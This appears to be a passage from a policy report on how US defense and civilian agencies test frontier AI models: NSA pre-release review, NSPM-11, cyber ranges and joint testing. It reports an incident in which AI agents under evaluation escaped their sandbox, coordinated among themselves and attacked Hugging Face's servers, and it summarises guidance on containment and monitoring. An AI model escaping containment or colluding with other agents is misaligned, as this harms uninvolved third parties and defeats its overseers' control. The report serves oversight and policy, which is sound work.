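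Michael's dual role raises a more general concern, because he both negotiated the contract with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment that justified the designation. Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had moved the job to his office and that his office had the right expertise. Lin found that the arrangement broke the regulations. She also noted that he emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

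Even his critics agree that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and a buyer can reasonably turn down a product because of its terms. But when the same official also certifies the product as dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether that is a safety finding or a negotiating tactic. For much the same reason, the law that created DOT&E separates testers from the people who buy weapons.

The dispute could also make suppliers less candid. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that the next company would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. A company in that position would have less reason to volunteer that its model isn't ready for some task, which testers would want to know. There is no evidence yet that other suppliers have held anything back.

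### What a purchase gives a tester

The Pentagon's experience with Claude shows how much access a customer can get:

- **A test before use.** The Pentagon and its contractors evaluated each new version and could keep it off their systems until they were satisfied.
- **Private questions.** Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Civilian testers who use a developer's own servers may have to trust the developer not to study their questions.
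- **A version with fewer restrictions.** In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Pentagon users already had more permissive terms.

CAISI gets some of the same things, but only when developers agree.

A customer's access also has gaps that matter for oversight. Claude Gov has only some of the public version's safeguards, so testing it may show what the model can do but not much about how easily a criminal could get past the public filters. Customers normally receive a model around its release or later, but an overseer wants answers before then. Access usually ends with the contract. The Pentagon now has less reason, and perhaps less opportunity, to test Claude, though the public still uses it.

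Civilian agencies also buy frontier models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Deals like this could require a company to let CAISI test every new version and publish a summary of the results. CAISI already helps GSA evaluate AI, so the two agencies could build on that work. But GSA moved to suspend Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order, so CAISI's right to test should not depend on any single purchase.

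Government buyers also have more power than the value of their contracts alone would give them. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the court that the designation and related restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, partly because defense contractors would drop its products. Threatening losses that large could probably get testers almost anything they asked for, which is a good reason to allow such threats only under clear legal rules.

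### What Congress could require

Congress has considered putting some of this testing into law. Both armed services committees included cross-functional teams for managing, overseeing and assessing AI models in their versions of the 2026 defense authorization act, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The teams would bring together staff from several offices, which could help the Pentagon compare suppliers' models consistently. No assessment by such a team appears to be public. A separate Pentagon steering committee on AI focuses mostly on developments outside the Pentagon. Its duties include assessing how adversaries may develop and use advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

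A newer proposal would make the companies report on themselves. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in 2026. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, as Vincent reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, which would include these deadlines:

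| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model | Seven days after discovering that it is material |
| Certify that its earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

The companies would also have to disclose who can access their weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or taken unprompted autonomous actions. The last item is the most interesting for civilian overseers because companies often sell closely related models to the Pentagon and the public, and both should probably worry about the same behavior.

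The bill's seven-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, which gives it some room to delay. The $100 million threshold may also cause disputes, because the 2025 contracts had ceilings of $200 million but no guaranteed orders of that size. Reports can't replace tests, since a company can't report a flaw it hasn't found. They would be most useful for helping testers decide what to look at next.

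Proposals like this often become law through the annual defense authorization act, and the 2027 act was still pending in early December 2026. As Vincent describes the bill, the reports would go to the Pentagon. To let civilian overseers benefit, Congress could require the Pentagon to share the reports on models' behavior with CAISI after removing military details.

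## The NSA's classified benchmark for commercial models

Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has had the director of the NSA decide which commercial models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before their release. Most of the rules for this decision are secret. The order gives the NSA a say over models that the government hasn't bought, and no other part of the Pentagon has had such a direct role in scrutinizing products meant for the public.

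### How the order came about

Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. OpenAI and other developers soon had similar models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Officials wanted to use these models to defend American networks without giving attackers the same help.

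Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The new element in Trump's AI cybersecurity order was the NSA's leading role. CAISI had already tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, though Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

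### From benchmark to early access

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure that a developer would go through roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. They had 60 days to do so. They consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.
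2. A developer with a promising model in training asks the government whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that reaches the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the White House science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST isn't on this second list, so the civilian testers have no guaranteed voice in the decision.
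4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The government's 30 days of access come before the release to trusted partners, which in turn comes before the public release. If two of those partners, such as a bank and a power company, then spend three weeks with the model, the public gets it at least seven weeks after the government does.

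In the third step, "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold or the verdict on a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both, and objects that the NSA director writes the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the government to catch mistakes.

The order doesn't describe what happens after a worrying result. It has no passing score for release, no required report to Congress, no deadline for the director's decision and no appeal. DOT&E can't stop a weapons program either, but it has to put its opinion in writing before full production.

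### How voluntary is it?

The order doesn't require developers to obtain a license or take part in the review, and it contains no penalty for releasing a model without one. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Defense One described this clause as a prohibition on mandatory approval, but it only stops the government from using this section of the order as its authority for a license. The government can still use other laws, as it did ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic under export control rules. Within 90 minutes the company had suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a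 nonprofit that is suing for the framework's text. According to the complaint, nobody had used that export control authority to control access to an AI model before.

A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply. In June, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) was already advising developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

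The review may also be stricter in practice than on paper. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the voluntary framework works partly as a licensing system. But he named no sources, models or dates, and "rejected" could mean a formal refusal or a company's decision to wait after informal pressure.

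### What NSPM-11 asks of the models the government uses

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI for military and intelligence work. While the order is about what a commercial model could do in the wrong hands, NSPM-11 is mostly about whether the government can depend on the models it uses itself. It requires those models to have four properties. The examples in the table describe an imaginary AI agent that handles supply requests at a military base.

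| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | It fills ordinary requests correctly |
| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions | It still copes when requests arrive on an unfamiliar form |
| Steerability | The ability to shape the system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | It puts medical supplies first once an officer tells it to |
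| Controllability | The ability to monitor the system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Staff notice a wrong order and cancel it before the truck leaves |

These are sensible goals, but their definitions contain no numbers, so someone still has to decide how many wrong orders are too many. Steerability is especially hard to test as written, because testers who can use a model but can't inspect it see only its answers and have to guess at its "internal behavior".

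The four properties also have little to do with whether a model endangers the public. A model would do well on all of them if it wrote working cyberattacks on request, on any network, exactly as its operator wanted, and had an off switch.

#### The NSA's share of the work

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. These could become the general test procedure that DOT&E's manual lacks. But two White House officials are to review the methods "prior to publication, where appropriate", so civilians may never see them.

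The memorandum also assigns work to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, founded in 2023 as the AI Security Center. The center is supposed to help willing companies protect their models from theft and from rivals who copy a model by training on its answers. It can share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, and help vet employees and secure data centers. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the center, and assigns the decision on covered models to the NSA director personally.

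#### What went with NSM-25

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum, and doesn't mention CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department. CAISI kept its agreements with developers but lost the presidential instruction requiring other agencies to share their test results with it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change as bringing testing in-house and making assurance a term of the contract. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had criticized CDAO's reticence in 2025, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see "a dramatic break" and that the memorandum emphasizes the right things about testing. Both descriptions seem fair, because a program manager who buys a model for the military still has to test it, but the civilian center lost its formal role in the system.

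#### Which deadlines the agencies met

The White House says the agencies finished the framework for covered models by the 1 August deadline. The order also set a 2 July deadline for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July. GOLD EAGLE was already receiving reports of flaws by then, so it may have started on time.

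The deadlines in NSPM-11 are harder to check. An updated directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex were due by 3 September, and the NSA's test methods by 3 October. It is unclear whether the agencies delivered the test methods on time, and they could have done so without public notice.

### A framework that is unclassified but unpublished

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The framework is unclassified, unlike the benchmark and the threshold, but the official said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the White House arranged to go through the finished version with companies the next day.

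The White House also told major developers in August that the testing program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. Defense One, which reported this, gave no reason. One reason may be that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA before release. But American developers release open-weight models too, and testing before release matters most for these, because a developer can't change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, as OpenAI can with a model that runs on its own servers.

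The number of models that have gone through the review isn't publicly known. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to frontier developers. He didn't name the companies or say whether any had shared an unreleased model.

### The civilian center goes quieter

On 9 June, a week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The center had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June.

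Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure. But he argued that published findings help researchers outside the government, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible.

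The halt can't have been complete, because CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out after the July tests, and the DualChem chemistry benchmark followed in October. These exceptions suggest the government is more willing to publish results on Chinese models, or averages over many models, than results on a particular American model. That would be unfortunate for the American public, which mostly wants to know about the models it uses. The instruction isn't public, so this is a guess based on what has been published.

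### The lawsuit over the rules

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms they accepted and the legal basis for the program. It sued the agencies on 1 September. Its case is stronger because it isn't asking for the benchmark or the threshold, so the agencies can't respond simply by citing classified attack methods.

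The complaint makes a good argument that the documents are needed soon. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and the government may apply the framework each time. If the case takes a year, the documents will arrive after several rounds of decisions that nobody could examine. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further, asserting that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order doesn't grant that power, and without the framework Protect Democracy can't easily prove that officials have taken it.

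No ruling appears to be public as of early December. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter reported by Semafor.

Responsibility for AI policy has shifted since then, at least formally. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose job includes overseeing the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The group has no publicly known role in testing models.

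### What secrecy protects

A benchmark stops being useful if developers can train on it. The NSA's benchmark may also contain information about how to carry out real attacks. For example, a task built around an unpatched flaw in a common router would reveal that flaw to anyone who read it. These are strong reasons to keep the tasks secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold everything else about the benchmark.

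| Item | Status | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Classified | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them |
| Threshold | Classified, but shared with developers "as appropriate" | Developers could aim just below it, and foreign governments would learn what worries the NSA |
| Attempts, tools and time allowed per task | Not public | Small, if the description is general |
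| Text of the framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Small |
| Companies and models reviewed | Not public | Companies could lose commercial secrets about unreleased products |

If the government tells developers the threshold, keeping it secret does little to stop them from gaming it and mainly prevents everyone else from knowing it.

The third row matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks, the threshold is half of them, and a model has a 10% chance of solving any task on a single attempt. If the NSA allows one attempt per task, the model should solve about five and fall far below the threshold. If it allows 20 independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the chance for each task is

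1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

and the model should solve about 44. The same model is then well over the threshold. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the second method is probably closer to real danger, but nobody outside can find out which one the NSA uses. It could publish the number of attempts without revealing a single task.

Outside checking also catches ordinary mistakes, such as a broken task that no model can solve. The government can do some of this internally, since the director has to consult CISA and the White House. But officials who have to approve a result quickly are unlikely to rerun the test. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's model, it showed a workable compromise by keeping some benchmarks private while still explaining how it calculated the scores.

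The Congressional Research Service points out that a federal collection of sensitive model details and cyber threat data could itself become a target for attackers.

### A tester that also breaks into networks

The NSA employs people who attack well-defended networks for a living, which is both its main qualification and the main reason to worry about it. These people can probably distinguish a dangerous capability from a merely impressive one better than anyone at a university. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and on Anthropic's filters contradicts that, at least for commercial safeguards, but he may well be right about attacks on government networks or encryption.

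But the NSA also wants to use these models. It has experimentally used versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Defense One and based on information from current and former officials. It has also reportedly evaluated how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Spying on foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, so it would be surprising if it had no interest in such a tool.

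This interest could distort the NSA's judgment in more than one direction:

- It might set the threshold low, because each covered model is one that the government can ask to see early.
- It might prefer a long delay before public release, which would prolong its advantage over foreign defenders.
- It might be reluctant to recommend that a developer remove a hacking skill it finds useful.
- It might go easy on a company whose models it needs.

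The last worry is plausible. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, during the export control dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Another part of the government caused that interruption, but a dispute with a supplier could also harm an agency that relies on its model.

But the NSA also has to protect the government's most sensitive systems, so it suffers if a model makes attacks easier for everyone. A low threshold or a long delay would also make the review too strict, but leniency is more dangerous for the public, especially if the NSA leaves a useful hacking skill in place. People outside the agency might never learn that it had noticed the skill.

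#### The encryption warning

Events in December 2026 gave some evidence for both views. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. VandeHei reported that the administration asked the companies to pause this work. One fear was that China would steal it.

The NSA issued a public warning sooner than the companies expected, along with instructions for moving to safer encryption, even though breaking codes is part of its work and it could have kept the discovery secret and used it. OpenAI and Anthropic added on 5 December that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

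The NSA is considering new rules that would give it much more control. They include security clearances for people at AI companies who do sensitive cryptography, and limits on commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a fuller Chinese account of the same story, adds that companies would have to show the NSA any major code-breaking discovery first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

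Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign companies can do the same research and nobody can monopolize mathematics. The pause is already doing harm, because Anthropic reportedly stopped this work in October and Google in November, and these companies employ some of the best people to find and repair weak encryption. The proposed rules would also give the NSA the first look at each new weakness, which it might want to exploit. A civilian body with cleared staff could receive the same reports at the same time, which would make it harder for the NSA to withhold them.

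### Dangers that a hacking test leaves out

The classified benchmark covers cyberattacks but none of the other dangers that NSM-25 listed. A model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing toxic molecules could fall below the threshold, and the government would then have no reason under the order to ask for early access to it. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but without the NSA's authority, and it might not publish the result.

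Even for cyberattacks, the benchmark measures what a model can do rather than what it will do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and outside evaluators published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's silence and points out that researchers can't tell whether the federal review tests for such behavior.

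The text of the order suggests that the benchmark need not test whether an agent would attack targets it wasn't told to attack. An agent that solves a hacking task because a tester told it to gets the same score as one that would also attack a company nobody mentioned. To tell them apart, testers would have to give an agent an ordinary job, leave a way out of the test environment, and see whether the agent uses it.

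## Isolated ranges for testing dangerous AI systems

To find out whether an AI agent would attack a bystander, testers have to include a bystander in the test, preferably a simulated one. The Pentagon has long had a similar problem with cyberattacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are isolated imitations of computer networks where people can release malicious software or rehearse an attack.

### The National Cyber Range Complex

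The Pentagon's best-known cyber range began as a DARPA project, and the Test Resource Management Center has run it since 2012. It is now a group of ranges linked by a secure network, according to the center's *National Cyber Range Complex* page. The staff host tests of new equipment, train people and help them rehearse real missions.

Engineers build a network for each test. According to the Test Resource Management Center, the site on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida lets them imitate a Pentagon network, including bad connections and everyday traffic, and plug in real radios and other hardware. They can also set up "red", "blue" and "gray" areas for attackers, defenders and neutral parties. The gray area may be the most useful for testing AI agents, because it could hold a simulated bystander, such as a fictional hospital.

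The engineers also have to keep tests separate from one another. In 2016 the original range could run up to four tests at once, each at a different level of secrecy, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* page. The highest level was Top Secret with the extra restrictions that apply to intelligence.

Instruments record what happens during the test. The Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *National Cyber Range* page describes a closed system whose staff tailor the instruments to each test and analyze the data afterward. With good records, testers can work out which step let an attacker in and whether the attacker succeeded through skill or luck.

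Testers have to restore every machine to its original state before the next run. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finding an administrator's password, and leaves a copy on the network whenever it does. With a reset after each run, it should succeed about twice in ten runs. Without resets, it can use the copy in every run after its first success, and the expected number of successes rises to more than six.

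*National Cyber Range Overview* calls realism in an isolated test environment "a special challenge" because the Pentagon's real networks are large and varied. Testing an AI agent adds to the difficulty because the agent may rely on looking things up online. A range without a convincing imitation of the internet could make it seem less capable than it is.

#### Who can book it

The center's page lists the Pentagon's cyber testing, training, experimentation and acquisition communities as users. A Wikipedia article, *National Cyber Range Complex*, adds "other government and industry users" but names none. The range's staff presented it to companies at a defense industry conference (National Cyber Range, 2017). Companies that build weapons for the Pentagon have an obvious reason to use the range, so "industry" may refer mostly to them.

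No public account appears to name a civilian agency that has tested a commercial AI model there. One may have done so without publicity, but CAISI couldn't count on getting a booking. The center may also have little spare capacity. Ferguson's *Addressing the Infrastructure Needs for Cybersecurity T&E* reports that it was already working to increase its capacity for cyber testing in 2017.

### When the system under test breaks out

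OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that the AI used previously unknown flaws, which it discovered by itself, to break into a third party's live network.

METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

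Ordinary malicious software can also escape from a range, but it mostly does what its author programmed it to do. An AI agent can look for a way out, try something else when the first attempt fails, and get help from other agents. Testers therefore have to assume that the agent may attack the barriers isolating the test environment, even if its task doesn't involve them.

Overseers most need the tests that are most likely to lead to such trouble, in which a model without safeguards gets hacking tools and works for hours. OpenAI later reported that it had expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls because it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the July break-in, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general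 goal.

### The October guidance for evaluators

Three months after the break-in, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. CAISI wrote it with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, and it is one of the few public documents on frontier models that the civilian and military testers have written together. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) points out that the guidance applies especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. CAISI often tests such models.

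The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If an agent emails a stranger because an attacker hid an order in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. It is a control incident if the agent sends the same email because it decided that this would help with its task. In a near-miss, a tester might discover that an agent could have reached the internet all day but never tried.

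The first practice concerns the test environment itself. Evaluators should:

- give an agent access only to what its task requires, and state its limits clearly in the instructions
- use machines that they discard after one test, where possible, and restrict communication between agents
- allow connections only to approved addresses, where possible, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway
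- watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved
- be able to stop an agent quickly

Clear instructions also make the results easier to interpret. If nobody told an agent that other companies' servers were off limits, testers can't easily tell whether it ignored a rule or misunderstood the job.

The agencies tell evaluators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so evaluators should have a red team attack the controls before relying on them. People or AI systems can carry out these attacks, but evaluators should use AI only where a breakout couldn't damage critical systems. The agencies also recommend drills, a scale for the severity of incidents, a way for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent evaluators.

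The later practices cover monitoring, collecting evidence, shutting agents down and checking containment before restarting. The last three cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These matter because the July incident harmed a company that had no role in the test.

This is sensible advice, and much of it is ordinary network security. A military range already has some of the recommended features, including isolation and instruments. But the advice is voluntary, and some details are unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, companies and universities. It lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers and users among the subjects for further work.

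### Ranges built by a civilian institute

UK AISI, a research organization in the British government's science and technology department, has built its own cyber ranges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute first adapted public hacking exercises, but these were too simple and rarely included defensive monitoring. It then started designing whole networks.

One of these, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network with a 32-step attack, like the one in the Kimi K3 test. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

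The institute's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate areas for office work, management and research, and protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators.

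The models started with access to the network but no passwords for it. They had to gain administrative control of the research area without being told how.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate under the same conditions above 78% with 95% confidence. Its fastest reported success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

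The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI defender to respond to alarms. One important Windows defense was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

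These results are therefore weak evidence of how a well-staffed bank would fare. They are better evidence of rapid progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar advantages and failed every time.

#### What the British experience suggests

A civilian body can build a demanding range and test unreleased frontier models on it, as UK AISI did with outside help. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so an intelligence agency gave advice while a civilian institute ran the test and published the results in a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). CAISI could seek the same kind of help from the NSA without moving its tests to a military site.

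Design probably accounts for most of the cost. At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and even a small team's pay for that period would be many times higher.

The range also became outdated quickly. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that he and his colleagues had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". Once the best models succeed every time, the success rate no longer distinguishes between them, though time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed well under half the time of GPT-6 Astra. A civilian tester would still need money to build a series of increasingly difficult ranges, rather than just one.

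The router mistake was inside the range and only made the attack easier, but a similar mistake in the range's outer boundary could let a model without safeguards reach real computers. In a separate two-week exercise, the institute's staff used AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. AISI reported that they found and fixed a flaw that let attackers impersonate other users. Other evaluators could copy the exercise. No public evidence suggests that a military range would be free of such errors.

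### The planned AI test range

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may get a range specifically for AI. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security, Trump gave two senior officials 90 days to write a plan for access to advanced computing. According to the White House, the plan should include an AI test range "for national security use cases", but only if Congress provides the money.

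The memorandum doesn't say what the range would contain. The range could be meant to test whether the military's own agents work reliably or what a commercial model could do to a power grid. The first seems more likely, because most of the memorandum concerns AI that the government uses. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes the range as part of the national security agencies' own means of checking AI.

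The officials had to coordinate the plan with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. They could consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, but didn't have to.

The plan was due by 3 September. As of early December 2026, neither the plan nor any funding for the range appears to be public, and it is unclear whether anyone has started building it.

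### Taking a civilian test to a military range

To test an unreleased model at the National Cyber Range Complex, CAISI would first need the Pentagon to accept it as a user and find it a slot. The test might also need many copies of the same network. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours add up to roughly 185 hours, so it must have run several attempts at once. A dozen identical simple networks may be more useful for such tests than one elaborate network.

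Security clearances are a manageable problem for CAISI's own staff. The range can also operate at several classification levels, so an unclassified test may be possible. Outside experts, particularly foreign ones, would be harder to include. CAISI tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and a similar joint test in a classified facility would probably take much longer to arrange.

If anyone can download a model's weights, CAISI can bring a copy to the range. With a closed model, the developer would have to let the range connect to its servers or hand over the weights, which it would probably be reluctant to do. NSPM-11 called for exchanges of data and models between secure networks, but those are for the national security agencies' own missions.

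A connection protects the developer's weights but makes the range less isolated. CAISI could let through only the text that passes between the model and the test machines, and record all of it, but nobody could read it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 a second. Even if nine tenths of that was text the model had already seen, the rest would come to about 100 words a second. An automatic monitor would have to watch the text, and the October guidance recommends testing such monitors as well.

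Handing over the weights would work only if the range had enough **computing power** to run the model. A range built to simulate office networks may not have the specialized chips that a frontier model needs. The White House's request for a plan to build high-security AI computing centers suggests that these chips are scarce on secure networks. Connecting the range to the developer would mostly solve this problem.

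CAISI and the Pentagon would need to agree in writing on **the right to publish** before the test. The complex also helps the Pentagon improve its offensive cyber capabilities, so its staff have good reasons to keep some methods and network designs secret. Civilian participants in SABER, DARPA's field exercises, already work under similar limits. CAISI could agree to withhold those details as long as it could name the model and publish the number of runs, the success rate, the cost and the main conditions. UK AISI published all of this about Zero Energy.

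For most tests of commercial models, CAISI would probably do better with its own range on rented servers, designed with advice from the NSA. It already runs some evaluations in the cloud, and it wouldn't have to compete with weapons programs for range time. A military range makes more sense when a test involves secret attack methods, a copy of a military network, or equipment that is hard to simulate, such as radios. Even then, CAISI should get the publication terms in writing first, because it would have little bargaining power once the results were on the Pentagon's computers.

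## Proposals to share defense testing capacity with civilian overseers

CAISI would have to negotiate each visit to a military range separately. Since 2025, officials and policy researchers have proposed more permanent ways for defense and civilian agencies to work together on testing. In late 2026, members of Congress instead drafted bills that would give the main job to the Commerce Department.

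### The AI Action Plan

Joint testing was one theme of the United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration released that July. It recommended, among other things, that:

- DARPA lead a research program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and robustness
- the Pentagon, CAISI and several other agencies organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses
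- the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation pay for testbeds where researchers can try out AI for uses such as farming, transport and health care
- the Pentagon set up a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems, starting with a study of what it would need
- CAISI hold at least two meetings a year where agencies and researchers compare evaluation methods
- agencies that lack AI specialists borrow them from other agencies through a talent exchange

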